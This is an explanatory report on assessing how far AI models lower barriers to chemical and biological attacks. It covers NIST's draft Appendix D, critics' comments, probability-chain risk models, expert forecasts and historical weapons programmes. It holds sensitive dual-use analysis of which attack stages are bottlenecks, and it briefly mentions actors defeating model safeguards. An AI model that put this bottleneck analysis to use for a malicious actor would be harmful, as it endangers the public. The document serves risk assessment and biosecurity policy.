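# Assessing which barriers to chemical and biological misuse an AI model could remove

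## What a barrier assessment is and what it covers

A barrier assessment estimates how far an AI model lowers the obstacles facing someone who wants to cause harm with chemistry or biology. These obstacles, or barriers, include the need for scientific skill, materials, laboratory space, money and time, as well as any restrictions the developer has put on the model. The assessments cover foundation models, which are large systems trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, such as those behind commercial chatbots. Developers, government institutes and outside evaluators carry out the assessments.

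Assessors often start from a test result, such as a model answering hard biology questions, perhaps better than many biologists do. They can't tell from the score alone which obstacle has become smaller, or for whom. A trained virologist may learn nothing from the answers, while someone without training may learn a good deal but still lack a laboratory, materials and hands-on skill. If the model refuses dangerous questions, its knowledge helps only the people who can get past the refusal.

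Appendix D of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) is one public scheme for breaking the question into parts. The AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards agency, wrote these voluntary guidelines and released them as a second public draft in January 2025. According to the notice released with the draft, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute added the appendix, which covers chemistry and biology, in a revision that drew on comments from more than 70 experts.

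### The basic terms

A baking example can explain most of the vocabulary. Suppose beginners produce a decent sourdough loaf in 30 of 100 attempts when they can search the web, and in 50 of 100 when they also have a chatbot. Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with a model over what they can do without it, so the chatbot's uplift here is 20 percentage points. The web-search group is the baseline, the condition the assessor compares against. A different baseline can give a different uplift. The chatbot would look impressive compared with beginners who had no help, but it might look useless compared with beginners who had an experienced baker helping them.

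Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. A cookbook author can write "knead until elastic", but the reader learns what elastic dough feels like through practice. Laboratory work requires a lot of tacit knowledge, which is the main reason a good written answer doesn't guarantee a successful experiment.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. NIST defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and size, so marginal risk is broader than uplift. A model can give large uplift on one task and add almost no risk, because the actor (the person or group whose possible misuse is under assessment) fails at another task.

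Uplift and marginal risk also tend to use different baselines. Trials of uplift usually compare a model with internet search. For marginal risk, NIST tells assessors to count existing AI models among the tools an actor already has. If last year's chatbot got the bakers to 45 loaves, the new one gives 20 points of uplift over web search but only 5 over its predecessor. A developer who reports only the gain over the previous model can let a large total build up over several releases without ever announcing a large increase. Reporting only the gain over web search attributes to the new model help that was already available. Readers therefore need to know which baseline the assessor used.

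### Who the actor is

NIST first separates state actors, who often have teams of scientists and specialised facilities, from non-state actors, who usually lack some of these. It then offers three illustrative non-state profiles:

- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possibly access to relevant facilities;
- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a doctorate in a relevant branch of biology;
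- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but limited expertise and resources.

The assessor describes each actor along four dimensions. The first is scientific expertise, which includes book learning, laboratory experience, tacit knowledge and whether the actor knows people who can help with technical problems. The second is available time, including any deadlines that the actor or others set. The third is the ability to acquire materials, which includes access to facilities, suppliers and money. The fourth is the ability to access and use foundation models. NIST includes here skill at drawing out what a model can do, for instance by building tools around it or training it further on private data, as well as the ability to defeat its safeguards or steal the model.

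These descriptions feed into what NIST calls a threat profile, which sets out the actor, the harm, the chain of tasks that leads to it, and where in that chain the model's abilities matter. The chain is important because harm to the public often requires a series of tasks to succeed, and a model helps with only some of them. NIST adds that an actor may already have tools that work better than a foundation model, and that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk far more than anything about the model.

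### What stands in the way

NIST sorts barriers into three types. Technical barriers are the scientific difficulties of acquiring tacit knowledge, bridging disciplines that a single person rarely masters, and finding out why an experiment has failed. A model can lower these barriers with detailed guidance, possibly using images as well as text.

Operational barriers are logistical and include facilities, equipment, money, time, the number of people needed, and suppliers' checks on customers and orders. A model can't provide a facility, but it may help an actor plan with fewer resources or look for alternatives when a first choice is unavailable, so NIST treats these as barriers a model might help lower.

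People outside the field tend to forget motivational barriers. Someone has to think of using such a weapon, believe that it is feasible, and overcome fear of being caught or moral revulsion. A model could weaken some of these barriers just by making a complicated process look manageable, or by removing the need to recruit collaborators. This effect seems hard to measure well, though NIST suggests that trials record changes in participants' confidence and motivation as well as their success.

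The list of actor dimensions and the list of barriers only partly match, and NIST never compares them. Expertise belongs mainly with the technical barriers, while materials and time belong with the operational ones. Access to models, which depends on the developer's safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring, restricted accounts), has no counterpart among the three barrier types, because these safeguards determine whether the actor can get the model's help with the other barriers and don't make the chemistry or biology any harder. Motivation is a barrier type with no actor dimension of its own, although NIST elsewhere tells assessors to consider what malicious actors want and how many there may be.

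The categories of barrier also overlap. A model that explains why an experiment failed lowers a technical barrier, and if the actor then needs fewer attempts, it lowers an operational barrier by saving time. Assessors who score each barrier separately can easily count the same help twice.

A model that answers hard biology questions could help the three kinds of actor to different degrees, which its test score alone doesn't show. For a scientist with a doctorate, the answers within their own field change little, and the help, if any, is in neighbouring fields they never studied. A lone actor with little training has the most to learn, but would still have to obtain materials and facilities and do the bench work. An organised group may already have money and premises, and may lack exactly the expertise that the model offers, so the same score could matter more for this group than for either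 of the others. NIST suggests looking especially at whether a model reduces capability barriers for less sophisticated actors, which is reasonable as long as "less sophisticated" isn't taken to mean only people working alone.

### Which scenarios get a full assessment

Combining actors, agents and outcomes produces more scenarios than anyone can study, so NIST gives three factors for ranking them.

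Severity is the size and reach of the harm if the actor succeeds. Severity matters most for agents that spread from person to person and for those without reliable medical countermeasures. NIST counts illness, death, and damage to animals, plants, the economy and national security.

Counterfactual effect is the increase in risk over what the actor could already do without the model. It is marginal risk applied to one actor in one scenario. NIST points out that some actors already have a good chance of success, for example because they work in a professional laboratory. A model adds less risk in their case, so it may matter least for the most dangerous actor.

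The remaining factor is how likely models are to become able to overcome the barrier within the period the assessment covers. NIST expects this to vary by type of barrier, with models helping more readily with laboratory protocols than with obtaining specialised equipment. An assessor therefore has to forecast what future models will be able to do as well as test the current one.

NIST does not weight the three and leaves organisations to document their own weights. Ranking barriers also does not show how they combine. For example, an actor who gets past the technical barriers but not the operational ones may still achieve little.

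Most models don't need a detailed threat profile. NIST reserves these mainly for models that may advance what malicious actors can do, and lets other developers compare their model with one already in use. If researchers have studied model A in laboratory trials, and model B does much worse than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, B's developer might reasonably conclude that the risk is manageable. This comparison saves a great deal of money, but the conclusion depends on someone having studied A properly.

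A developer is badly placed to do the whole assessment alone, because it knows what its model can do but little about who might misuse it. Government agencies hold intelligence on actors and past incidents, so NIST wants the two to work together, with panels of scientists and security experts filling the gaps in what they know. Those gaps are large, and even the risk without AI, the baseline for measuring any increase, is uncertain because there have been few chemical and biological attacks. One method NIST mentions is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

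### What assessors publish and what they hold back

NIST advises deciding case by case what to make public. Its examples of information suitable for the public are the general framework for building scenarios, broad categories of actor, the dimensions of capability, the ranking factors, the general approach to quantifying risk, and how the organisation recruited its expert panels. Its examples of more sensitive information, which may be better kept to a limited group, are detailed scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios, newly discovered routes to harm, details of acquisition or of the steps in an attack, and information about specific pathogens. Assessors also have to consider whether individually harmless facts could be harmful together, as well as export controls and US rules on dual-use research, meaning research that could be used for good or harm.

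This is sensible, but it means an outsider can check the form of an assessment much better than its substance. For example, a developer can tell the public that it considered a lone actor with little expertise and judged the added risk acceptable, but the public will generally not see the probability behind that judgement.

### Where critics say the scheme falls short

The main objection to NIST's guidelines is that their scope is too narrow. NIST wrote them for foundation models, and a footnote in Appendix D excludes specialised chemical and biological AI models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity research group, argues against this limit in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a comment it sent to NIST in March 2025. The center is concerned with biological AI models, meaning models that help to analyse, predict or generate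 biological sequences, structures or functions.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argues that NIST names novel agents as an important threat but leaves out the models most likely to make them possible. Specialised models could make the worst outcome worse, whereas general language models mostly let more people attempt something already known. The Center therefore wants the guidelines to cover the largest biological models, either in their own section or at least with a flag wherever a recommendation fits them badly. It says these models already meet the US government's definition of a dual-use foundation model. That is debatable, since the definition requires use "across a wide range of contexts" and a model of proteins meets it only on a generous reading. NIST excluded specialised models because testing them takes different methods. It had also opened a separate request for information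 on them in October 2024.

Specialised models are hard for non-experts to use. If a chatbot can operate them on a beginner's behalf, the beginner gains abilities that testing either model alone would not reveal. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security complains that NIST's draft mentions this only briefly, in a passage on tools. The complaint about emphasis is fair, but it slightly understates the draft's coverage, because NIST also lists directing a person's use of specialised models and running them directly among the tasks an evaluator could measure.

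The center also wants far more attention to accidents, which the appendix covers in one sentence. Most people who use models for biology mean well, so the center expects a significant share of harmful cases to come from them. For example, a model might give instructions for a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic. The barrier scheme fits such a case poorly because a working scientist already has the training and materials, and has no harmful intent for a motivational barrier to stop.

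Testing itself can be dangerous. NIST observes that when the real task would involve making a dangerous agent, organisations typically prefer proxy tasks, which are harmless but need similar skills. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants NIST to go further and explicitly advise developers against running the real task with dangerous transmissible agents, because the test could cause an accident and would produce a written protocol that could be misused.

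It also asks how developers can know which safeguards work. It suggests adding groups to an uplift trial and giving each a version of the model with a different level of protection. This would measure the one actor dimension that the barrier list omits. A related gap is that NIST sets no risk limit for models and leaves each organisation to decide what level is acceptable. An assessor who follows Appendix D and finds that a barrier has dropped therefore has no guidance on how large a drop is too much. The Johns Hopkins group asked NIST to tie protective measures to levels of risk, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) put risk thresholds first among its five requested changes.

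### The draft's present status

There is no sign that NIST has answered these comments in a final version or withdrawn the document, which looks dormant. NIST (2026) still included it in a list of current drafts dated 2 March 2026, but this is weak evidence because the same list includes the 2024 draft that this one replaced. The last step recorded in *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry by the outside tracker Digital Policy Alert, is the close of comments on 15 March 2025. Meanwhile, NIST has published later papers in the same series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4.

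Politics probably explains some of this. The draft rests partly on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, and Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that President Trump revoked Biden's AI directives within a week of taking office. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to NIST. Its name changed again after an executive order in late September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

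The work has officially continued beyond the document. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still includes voluntary guidelines and unclassified evaluations in the center's remit, and lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks. New federal advice may come instead from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to produce recommendations on topics that include biosecurity, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

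## How the barriers are combined into one judgment

Describing the actor and listing the barriers, as NIST's appendix recommends, leaves the assessor with separate findings. One way to combine them is to treat the attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed. For one type of actor at a time, the assessor estimates the chance of getting past each barrier without the model, and then how much the model changes that chance. Multiplying the chances along the chain gives the overall chance of success without the model and with it. The assessor then has to state how far off both results could be.

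### A chain with invented numbers

Suppose an attack has three stages, and a certain kind of actor has a 0.2 chance of getting the materials, a 0.1 chance of doing the technical work and a 0.3 chance of carrying out the rest. The chance of succeeding at all three is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 6 in 1,000. If a new model raises the chance of success at the technical stage from 0.1 to 0.3, the overall chance rises to 0.018. The model has tripled the chance of a successful attack, but 982 attempts in 1,000 still fail, and reporting only one of these facts would be misleading.

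Now suppliers tighten their checks, and the chance of getting the materials falls to 0.05. The chance of success drops to 0.0045, which is lower than before the model existed. The model still raises the risk, because without it the chance under the tighter checks would be 0.0015. But it now adds 3 successes per 1,000 attempts instead of 12. Marginal risk therefore depends on the whole chain, so an assessor can't work it out by testing only the model.

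The same uplift in percentage points also has a larger effect at stages where people usually fail, so a model could do the most damage there. A rise from 0.1 to 0.3 at one stage triples the overall chance of success, while a rise from 0.7 to 0.9 increases it by less than a third. If actors already succeed at a stage nine times in ten, even perfect help increases the overall chance by only a ninth.

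Each starting number is a guess. If each could be three times too high or too low, and all three err in the same direction, the true answer could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.16. Unrelated errors partly cancel, which narrows the plausible range to roughly 0.0009 to 0.04 (the factor of 3 grows to about 6.7, or 3 to the power √3). The top of that range is still 45 times the bottom, so the uncertainty is much larger than the tripling the assessor wanted to measure. Assessors often calculate the combined uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from the range for each starting number, multiplies the values, repeats this many thousands of times and reports the spread of the results.

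### Why independence matters

Multiplying the chances of getting past two barriers gives the correct overall chance only if the second number is the chance of success among people who have already got past the first barrier, and these people are rarely average.

Suppose 90% of actors have a 0.1 chance of passing each of two barriers, while the other 10%, who are more capable or more patient, have a 0.6 chance at each. The average chance at each barrier is 0.15, and multiplying the averages gives 0.0225. The true share who pass both is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.045, twice as much. The more capable or patient group makes up 40% of those who pass the first barrier, so the average chance at the second barrier is 0.3 among the actors who reach it. With a third barrier of the same kind, multiplying the averages would understate the true figure almost sevenfold.

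Multiplying averages can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the model doubles the weaker group's chance of passing the first barrier, from 0.1 to 0.2, and doesn't help the abler group, the averages suggest that overall success rises by 60%, from 0.0225 to 0.036. It actually rises by 20%, from 0.045 to 0.054, because most of the people the model helps past the first barrier fail at the second. An assessor who ignores the differences between actors can therefore underestimate the overall danger while overestimating how much the model adds to it.

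Access to the model links the stages in a similar way, because an actor who gets past the developer's safeguards has the model's help at every stage and other actors have none. If half of actors get through, and the model raises their chance of passing each of two barriers from 0.1 to 0.3, the average chance of passing both is 0.05 across all actors, but multiplying the average chances for each barrier gives only 0.04.

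### A framework without numbers

Before estimating anything, someone has to decide which stages a model could affect. Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, offers a purely qualitative way to do this. (LLMs are large language models, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) He names five pathways through which a model could help someone produce a weapon:

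- brainstorming a production process, including the steps, equipment and expertise it requires;
- giving technical assistance when something goes wrong;
- writing code to simulate a step or evaluate a design;
- designing parts;
- sending a design to a manufacturing service.

Stewart thinks the brainstorming pathway adds little, since books and the web probably hold the same information, and that restricting it would usually be disproportionate. He expects code to be one of the main areas of help, but his examples are missiles and nuclear reactors, so this matters less for biology, where technical assistance seems more relevant. When he wrote, models could already diagnose problems from text logs, and he expected them to handle images and video soon. He found that models in early 2024 could not produce working engineering designs, so the last two pathways remained future concerns.

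For each kind of output, Stewart asks whether the model can produce it, and whether the model plays a new role or repackages what is online. On the second question, he singles out tacit knowledge, because the lack of it often stops novices. He then asks whether it is reasonable to expect a developer to block the output, whether laws such as export controls forbid it, and how practical control is when anyone can download open models.

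The question about repackaging is the most useful for a chain calculation, because it stops an assessor from counting information that a web search would find as uplift. But three of the five questions concern whether to restrict the output, not how large the risk is. Stewart gives no weights, probabilities or ranges, so two assessors could answer every question the same way and still disagree about whether the danger had doubled or barely changed. He also warns that some of the current protection comes from the models' weaknesses, such as their tendency to make things up, and could disappear quickly.

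### Asking experts for the final number

Another approach is to ask experts for the final probability and let them combine the barriers in their heads. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and how that probability would change under thirteen scenarios about what AI could do.

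In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year without any assumption about AI. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus.

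Participants then had to assume that developers protected their models against users who try to talk them out of refusing, and that the law required makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The estimated risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. This resembles the invented example, in which better supply controls cancelled the model's effect, except that here the risk ends slightly above its starting point. Participants considered both measures together, so the 0.4% doesn't show how much each contributes.

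The line around each median in the published chart is a confidence interval for that median, which a reader could mistake for the range of expert opinion. It shows how far the median might move with a different sample of experts. A group can disagree widely and still have a fairly stable median.

A follow-up survey better shows the extent of the disagreement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their question was a little broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

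The survey accompanied a laboratory trial of novices with and without LLMs. Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 12% of those with only the internet to complete the core tasks, and 27% of those who also had LLMs. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the 65 people who answered the survey a second time, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

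Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with LLMs and 5% without. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. The fivefold gain in laboratory success thus only about doubled the estimated risk, whereas it would multiply the risk by five in a simple chain with one type of actor. Respondents probably thought much of the risk came from other sources the question covered, such as trained scientists and laboratory accidents.

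The second survey's risk estimate is lower than the first survey's answers would imply. Most participants in the first expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The first group's forecasts implied that the risk for 2028 would then be about 1.5%, yet the second group, answering months later, still gave a median of 0.3%. Some of the gap may be due to the groups having different members. People may also be poor at predicting how a test result will change their minds, in which case forecasts of the form "if AI passes this test, the risk will be X" deserve less trust than unconditional forecasts.

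### Righetti's chain

The fullest public attempt to do the multiplication is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. Righetti had also worked on the 2025 expert survey and uses it as one of his inputs, so agreement between the report and the survey isn't independent confirmation.

Righetti's estimate covers one scenario, in which a person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He chose small actors partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. The estimate therefore leaves out states, large groups and non-contagious agents.

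The six factors in his model are the number of people with the education and money to try, the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, the share of those who would also manage the practical side in the real world, the share who would attempt it in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. The first four vary by education. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The brackets show 90% ranges.

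| Baseline estimate | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Would try, per million people a year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |

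For the two remaining factors, he uses a 20% chance (10–40%) that a release becomes an epidemic and 2.5 million deaths (0.1–10 million) if it does.

Righetti had to weigh conflicting sources for each of these figures. For laboratory success among PhDs, an earlier panel of 12 experts had estimated 55–75%, the 2025 survey implied about 11%, and a rough comparison with error rates in other technical work gave 13%. He settled on 20%, which differs from the other estimates partly because he allows for people who give up early. For the share who would try, he gives past plots and other kinds of violence more weight than the survey. Survey answers for PhDs ran from about 1 to 100 per million, and he found some so unreasonably high that he suspected people had misread the question. He could well be right, but his figure of 0.3 is then his own judgment, and it is the number that most needs outside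 evidence.

In the AI scenario, a randomised trial shows that AI raises the share of STEM bachelor's graduates who complete a full influenza protocol in three months by 10 percentage points, and a panel of judges gives AI-assisted attack plans an average score of 7 out of 9. From these results, Righetti estimates laboratory success rates of 11% for STEM bachelor's graduates, 40% for PhDs and 1% for others. He also doubles the share of non-PhDs who would try, assuming that more people attempt something when it looks feasible. In a second scenario, AI also helps identify a virus likely to spread, which raises the chance of an epidemic to 30% and the deaths to 10 million. All of these estimates assume that nobody adds further safeguards.

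| Result | Baseline | Laboratory and planning help | Virus identification as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.6%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,000–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |

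In the first AI scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the added people have no doctorate and Righetti considers them less likely to try. Multiplying his central estimates attributes about three quarters of the baseline risk to people with PhDs, but only about one fifth of the risk in the AI scenario. Without the assumption that more people would try, the yearly risk would be about 0.7%, so nearly half the increase comes from a guess about motivation that laboratory trials cannot test.

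When he varies one factor at a time, the effects are smaller. If the laboratory success rate among STEM bachelor's graduates rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If the share willing to try rises to 1 per million, they stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

Righetti recognizes the independence problem. He argues that people who succeed in the laboratory are probably unusually capable, so their operational chances should be higher than a typical novice's, and he adjusts for this by judgment to keep the model simple. The adjustment is hard to follow. He writes that he raises the figure for novices from about 20% to 50%, but the model's table has 26% and the summary table 33%. The summary also labels the figure as the share who would be "caught or stopped", although the calculation uses it as a success rate. Using 50% in the AI scenario would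 nearly double its result, to about 2% a year.

Righetti leaves operational success unchanged in the AI scenario, reasoning that better plans roughly offset the lower ability of the people who now get that far. This is plausible, but it means an assessor also can't tell from his results how much a model's planning ability matters on its own.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates. As a group, they put the yearly chance at 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with the laboratory and planning help, close to his figures. They had read his reasoning and numbers first, which may have pulled their estimates towards his. The experts' estimate alone rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, and their expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year, while his rose from 2,000 to 14,000. On some factors, individual reviewers gave 90% ranges that didn't overlap.

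### Are the numbers false precision?

An obvious objection to multiplying six guesses is that the result is also a guess, however precise it looks. Nobody has yet caused a deliberate epidemic of this kind, so there is no record to check the result against, and another year without one hardly distinguishes a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. The measurements behind the guesses are also unreliable. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uplift is hard to quantify because biological data are uncertain, environments vary and tacit knowledge plays a role.

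Earlier forecasts of this sort don't inspire confidence. Righetti himself cites a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. He also cites two analysts of nuclear terrorism who used similar models but reached very different conclusions, and notes a long dispute over whether such methods suit terrorism at all.

He defends using numbers because they make people say where they disagree, and he has put an interactive version of his model online so that readers can enter their own. This argument has some merit. In his table, the number of people with a relevant doctorate is uncertain by a factor of 10, and the share who would try by a factor of 100. Better laboratory trials would help with the skill estimates, but intelligence agencies are more likely to have evidence about intent. An assessor who wrote only that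 the AI model "somewhat increases" risk would give readers no reason to seek that evidence.

The follow-up survey also supports the defence. The 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, close to the whole group's 0.3%, and their answers were widely spread too. If the disagreement were mainly about whether novices can do laboratory work, their answers should have differed clearly from the rest of the group's. The group's answers did move closer together after everyone saw the trial's results, but Parry and colleagues had also shown people each other's forecasts, so they may have converged just by copying each other.

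A median can also hide disagreement. When the 2025 survey asked whether a design capable of causing an epidemic already exists, the answers fell into two clusters, and a figure between them would reflect a view few respondents held. Righetti gave that part of the survey little weight for this reason.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk (2024)* makes the more basic criticism that existing studies are at an early stage, often speculative and limited in method. It calls for both a sound account of how AI would raise the risk and a robust way of testing that account. This is a reason not to trust today's outputs, but little reason to avoid building chains, since a chain is one way to write down such an account so that someone can test it.

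The relative increases seem somewhat more reliable than the absolute levels. When an assessor divides the result with the model by the result without it, uncertain factors that are the same in both cancel out, such as the deaths an epidemic would cause in Righetti's first AI scenario. The central estimates above imply that the chance of an outbreak rises roughly two- to ninefold, although they assume different AI abilities. By comparison, the middle half of forecasters' estimates of the absolute chance spanned a 200-fold range. The increase is also closer to what someone deciding about a particular model needs to know.

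The level of risk still matters for deciding how much to spend on protection, and a single figure for it does imply more precision than the estimate has. Righetti values the extra 12,000 expected deaths a year in his first AI scenario at about $100 billion, but he puts the plausible range for that scenario at $10 billion to $1 trillion. A fair summary of his result is that the yearly chance of an epidemic rises severalfold from somewhere between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 70.

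## What past programmes and attacks show

People tried to make chemical and biological weapons long before AI models could help, and where they failed is evidence about which barriers stopped them. Assessors can use this evidence to check the guesses in a chain calculation, but the check is weak because there are few cases and the best documented ones are atypical.

### Counting the incidents

The main public count comes from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland. Its Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN) database held 517 events from 1990 to 2017, according to *Pick Your POICN*, the paper that introduced it. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes its successor, which has 593 events up to 2024. Only 284 of these were attacks or attempted attacks, and many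 of the rest were plots that were never carried out. At least 43% of those 284 took place amid an active insurgency.

Attackers used a chemical agent in 83.5% of the 284 cases and a biological one in 9.9%, or 28 cases. About half of the biological events, including plots, involved toxins, which are poisons from living things and do not spread from person to person. Binder records no biological attack since 2011 that used anything other than a toxin.

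The gap in deaths is even wider. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, used the same database up to 2020 and counted 965 deaths in chemical events and 19 in biological ones, an average of 2.2 deaths per chemical event and 0.15 per biological event. These averages include plots that never became attacks, so the averages for actual attacks are higher. The totals are uncertain. Tin and colleagues count about 980 deaths in all, while Binder, with four more years of data, counts 546 people known to have died from the agents themselves. Stricter rules about cause of death may explain some of the difference. Still, Tin and colleagues found about fifty times as many deaths from chemical events as from biological ones, and a recount is unlikely to eliminate a gap that large.

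### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult, pursued both chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s under the same leaders and with the same money, which makes it the closest thing in history to a controlled comparison of the two. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and that it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. He relies largely on *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011), who interviewed former leaders of the cult, and he worked on the early stages of that project.

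Aum Shinrikyo's biological effort began in 1990 and focused on botulinum toxin and later anthrax. Members released large volumes of both products in and around Tokyo, and apparently nobody fell ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. The most likely reason is that the cult never had a harmful strain of either bacterium. Bleek thinks it would probably have failed anyway, because it would have struggled to grow the bacteria, protect its own people and spread the product. If he is right, help with any one of these stages would have changed very little.

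The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral work in virology. But anthrax and botulinum toxin both come from bacteria, and he had little practical skill in growing them.

The chemical effort killed people on several occasions. In March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* gives 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries of any severity. The chemist who led the work had a master's degree in organic chemistry, as Tin and colleagues note. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the interview project, described the difference between the programmes in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical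 Terrorism Threat* (2011). Growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, he said, whereas with chemical weapons an appropriately trained person can "follow the recipe".

Aum Shinrikyo overcame the technical barrier by making sarin, but then struggled with the operational one. David Manheim, who founded a research group on existential risks, told Transformer that the cult never worked out where and how to release the agent. Transformer estimated that the original plan could have killed hundreds of people, and possibly thousands.

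The cult's chemical work may have gone better than its biological work partly by luck in staffing, since it had an organic chemist for its chemistry but a virologist for its work on bacteria. Some of the biological failure had nothing to do with skill. The cult tested its supposed botulinum toxin on mice, saw no effect, and sprayed it from trucks anyway. A chatbot might have warned that the product was useless, but the cult already had that evidence from its mouse tests.

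### The anthrax letters and the Soviet programme

In 2001 someone posted anthrax to US news organisations and members of Congress, killing five people. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008, so the case never went to trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Apart from this attack and Aum's efforts, Bleek knows of no non-state attempt to make and spread anthrax or any aerosolised biological weapon.

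If the official account is right, the attacker faced almost none of the usual obstacles, because he already had the skill, the material and the laboratory, and he needed no accomplices. A chatbot would have added next to nothing. Binder finds more broadly that sophisticated biological work by non-state actors is extremely rare and confined to crimes involving insiders.

State programmes had far more resources and still took years. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former weapons scientists from the US and Soviet programmes. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she describes Vector, a Soviet virus facility founded in the 1970s. Its staff were excellent virologists with no weapons experience, and they needed about five years to learn the work, even though scientists from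 an existing weapons facility trained them. Veterans of the US programme, who had started from scratch, told her it took about two decades before they felt they knew their agents well enough.

| | Aum, chemical | Aum, biological | 2001 letters (official account) | Soviet programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Chemist with a master's degree | Virologist working on bacteria, and a physician | Career anthrax researcher | Leading scientists, trained by weapons specialists |
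| Materials | Made its own sarin | Probably never had a harmful strain | Available at work | State laboratories and factories |
| Money | Millions of dollars, shared by both programmes | Same | Little beyond the employer's equipment | State budget |
| Organisation | Secretive inner circle | Same | One person | Huge, secret and fragmented |
| Time | Up to five years, with a break | 1990 to about 1993, with a break | Unclear, after a long career | Decades, including five years of learning at Vector |
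| Result | 14 dead in Tokyo, and earlier deaths | No known human casualties | Five dead | Large stocks, and an accidental leak in 1979 |

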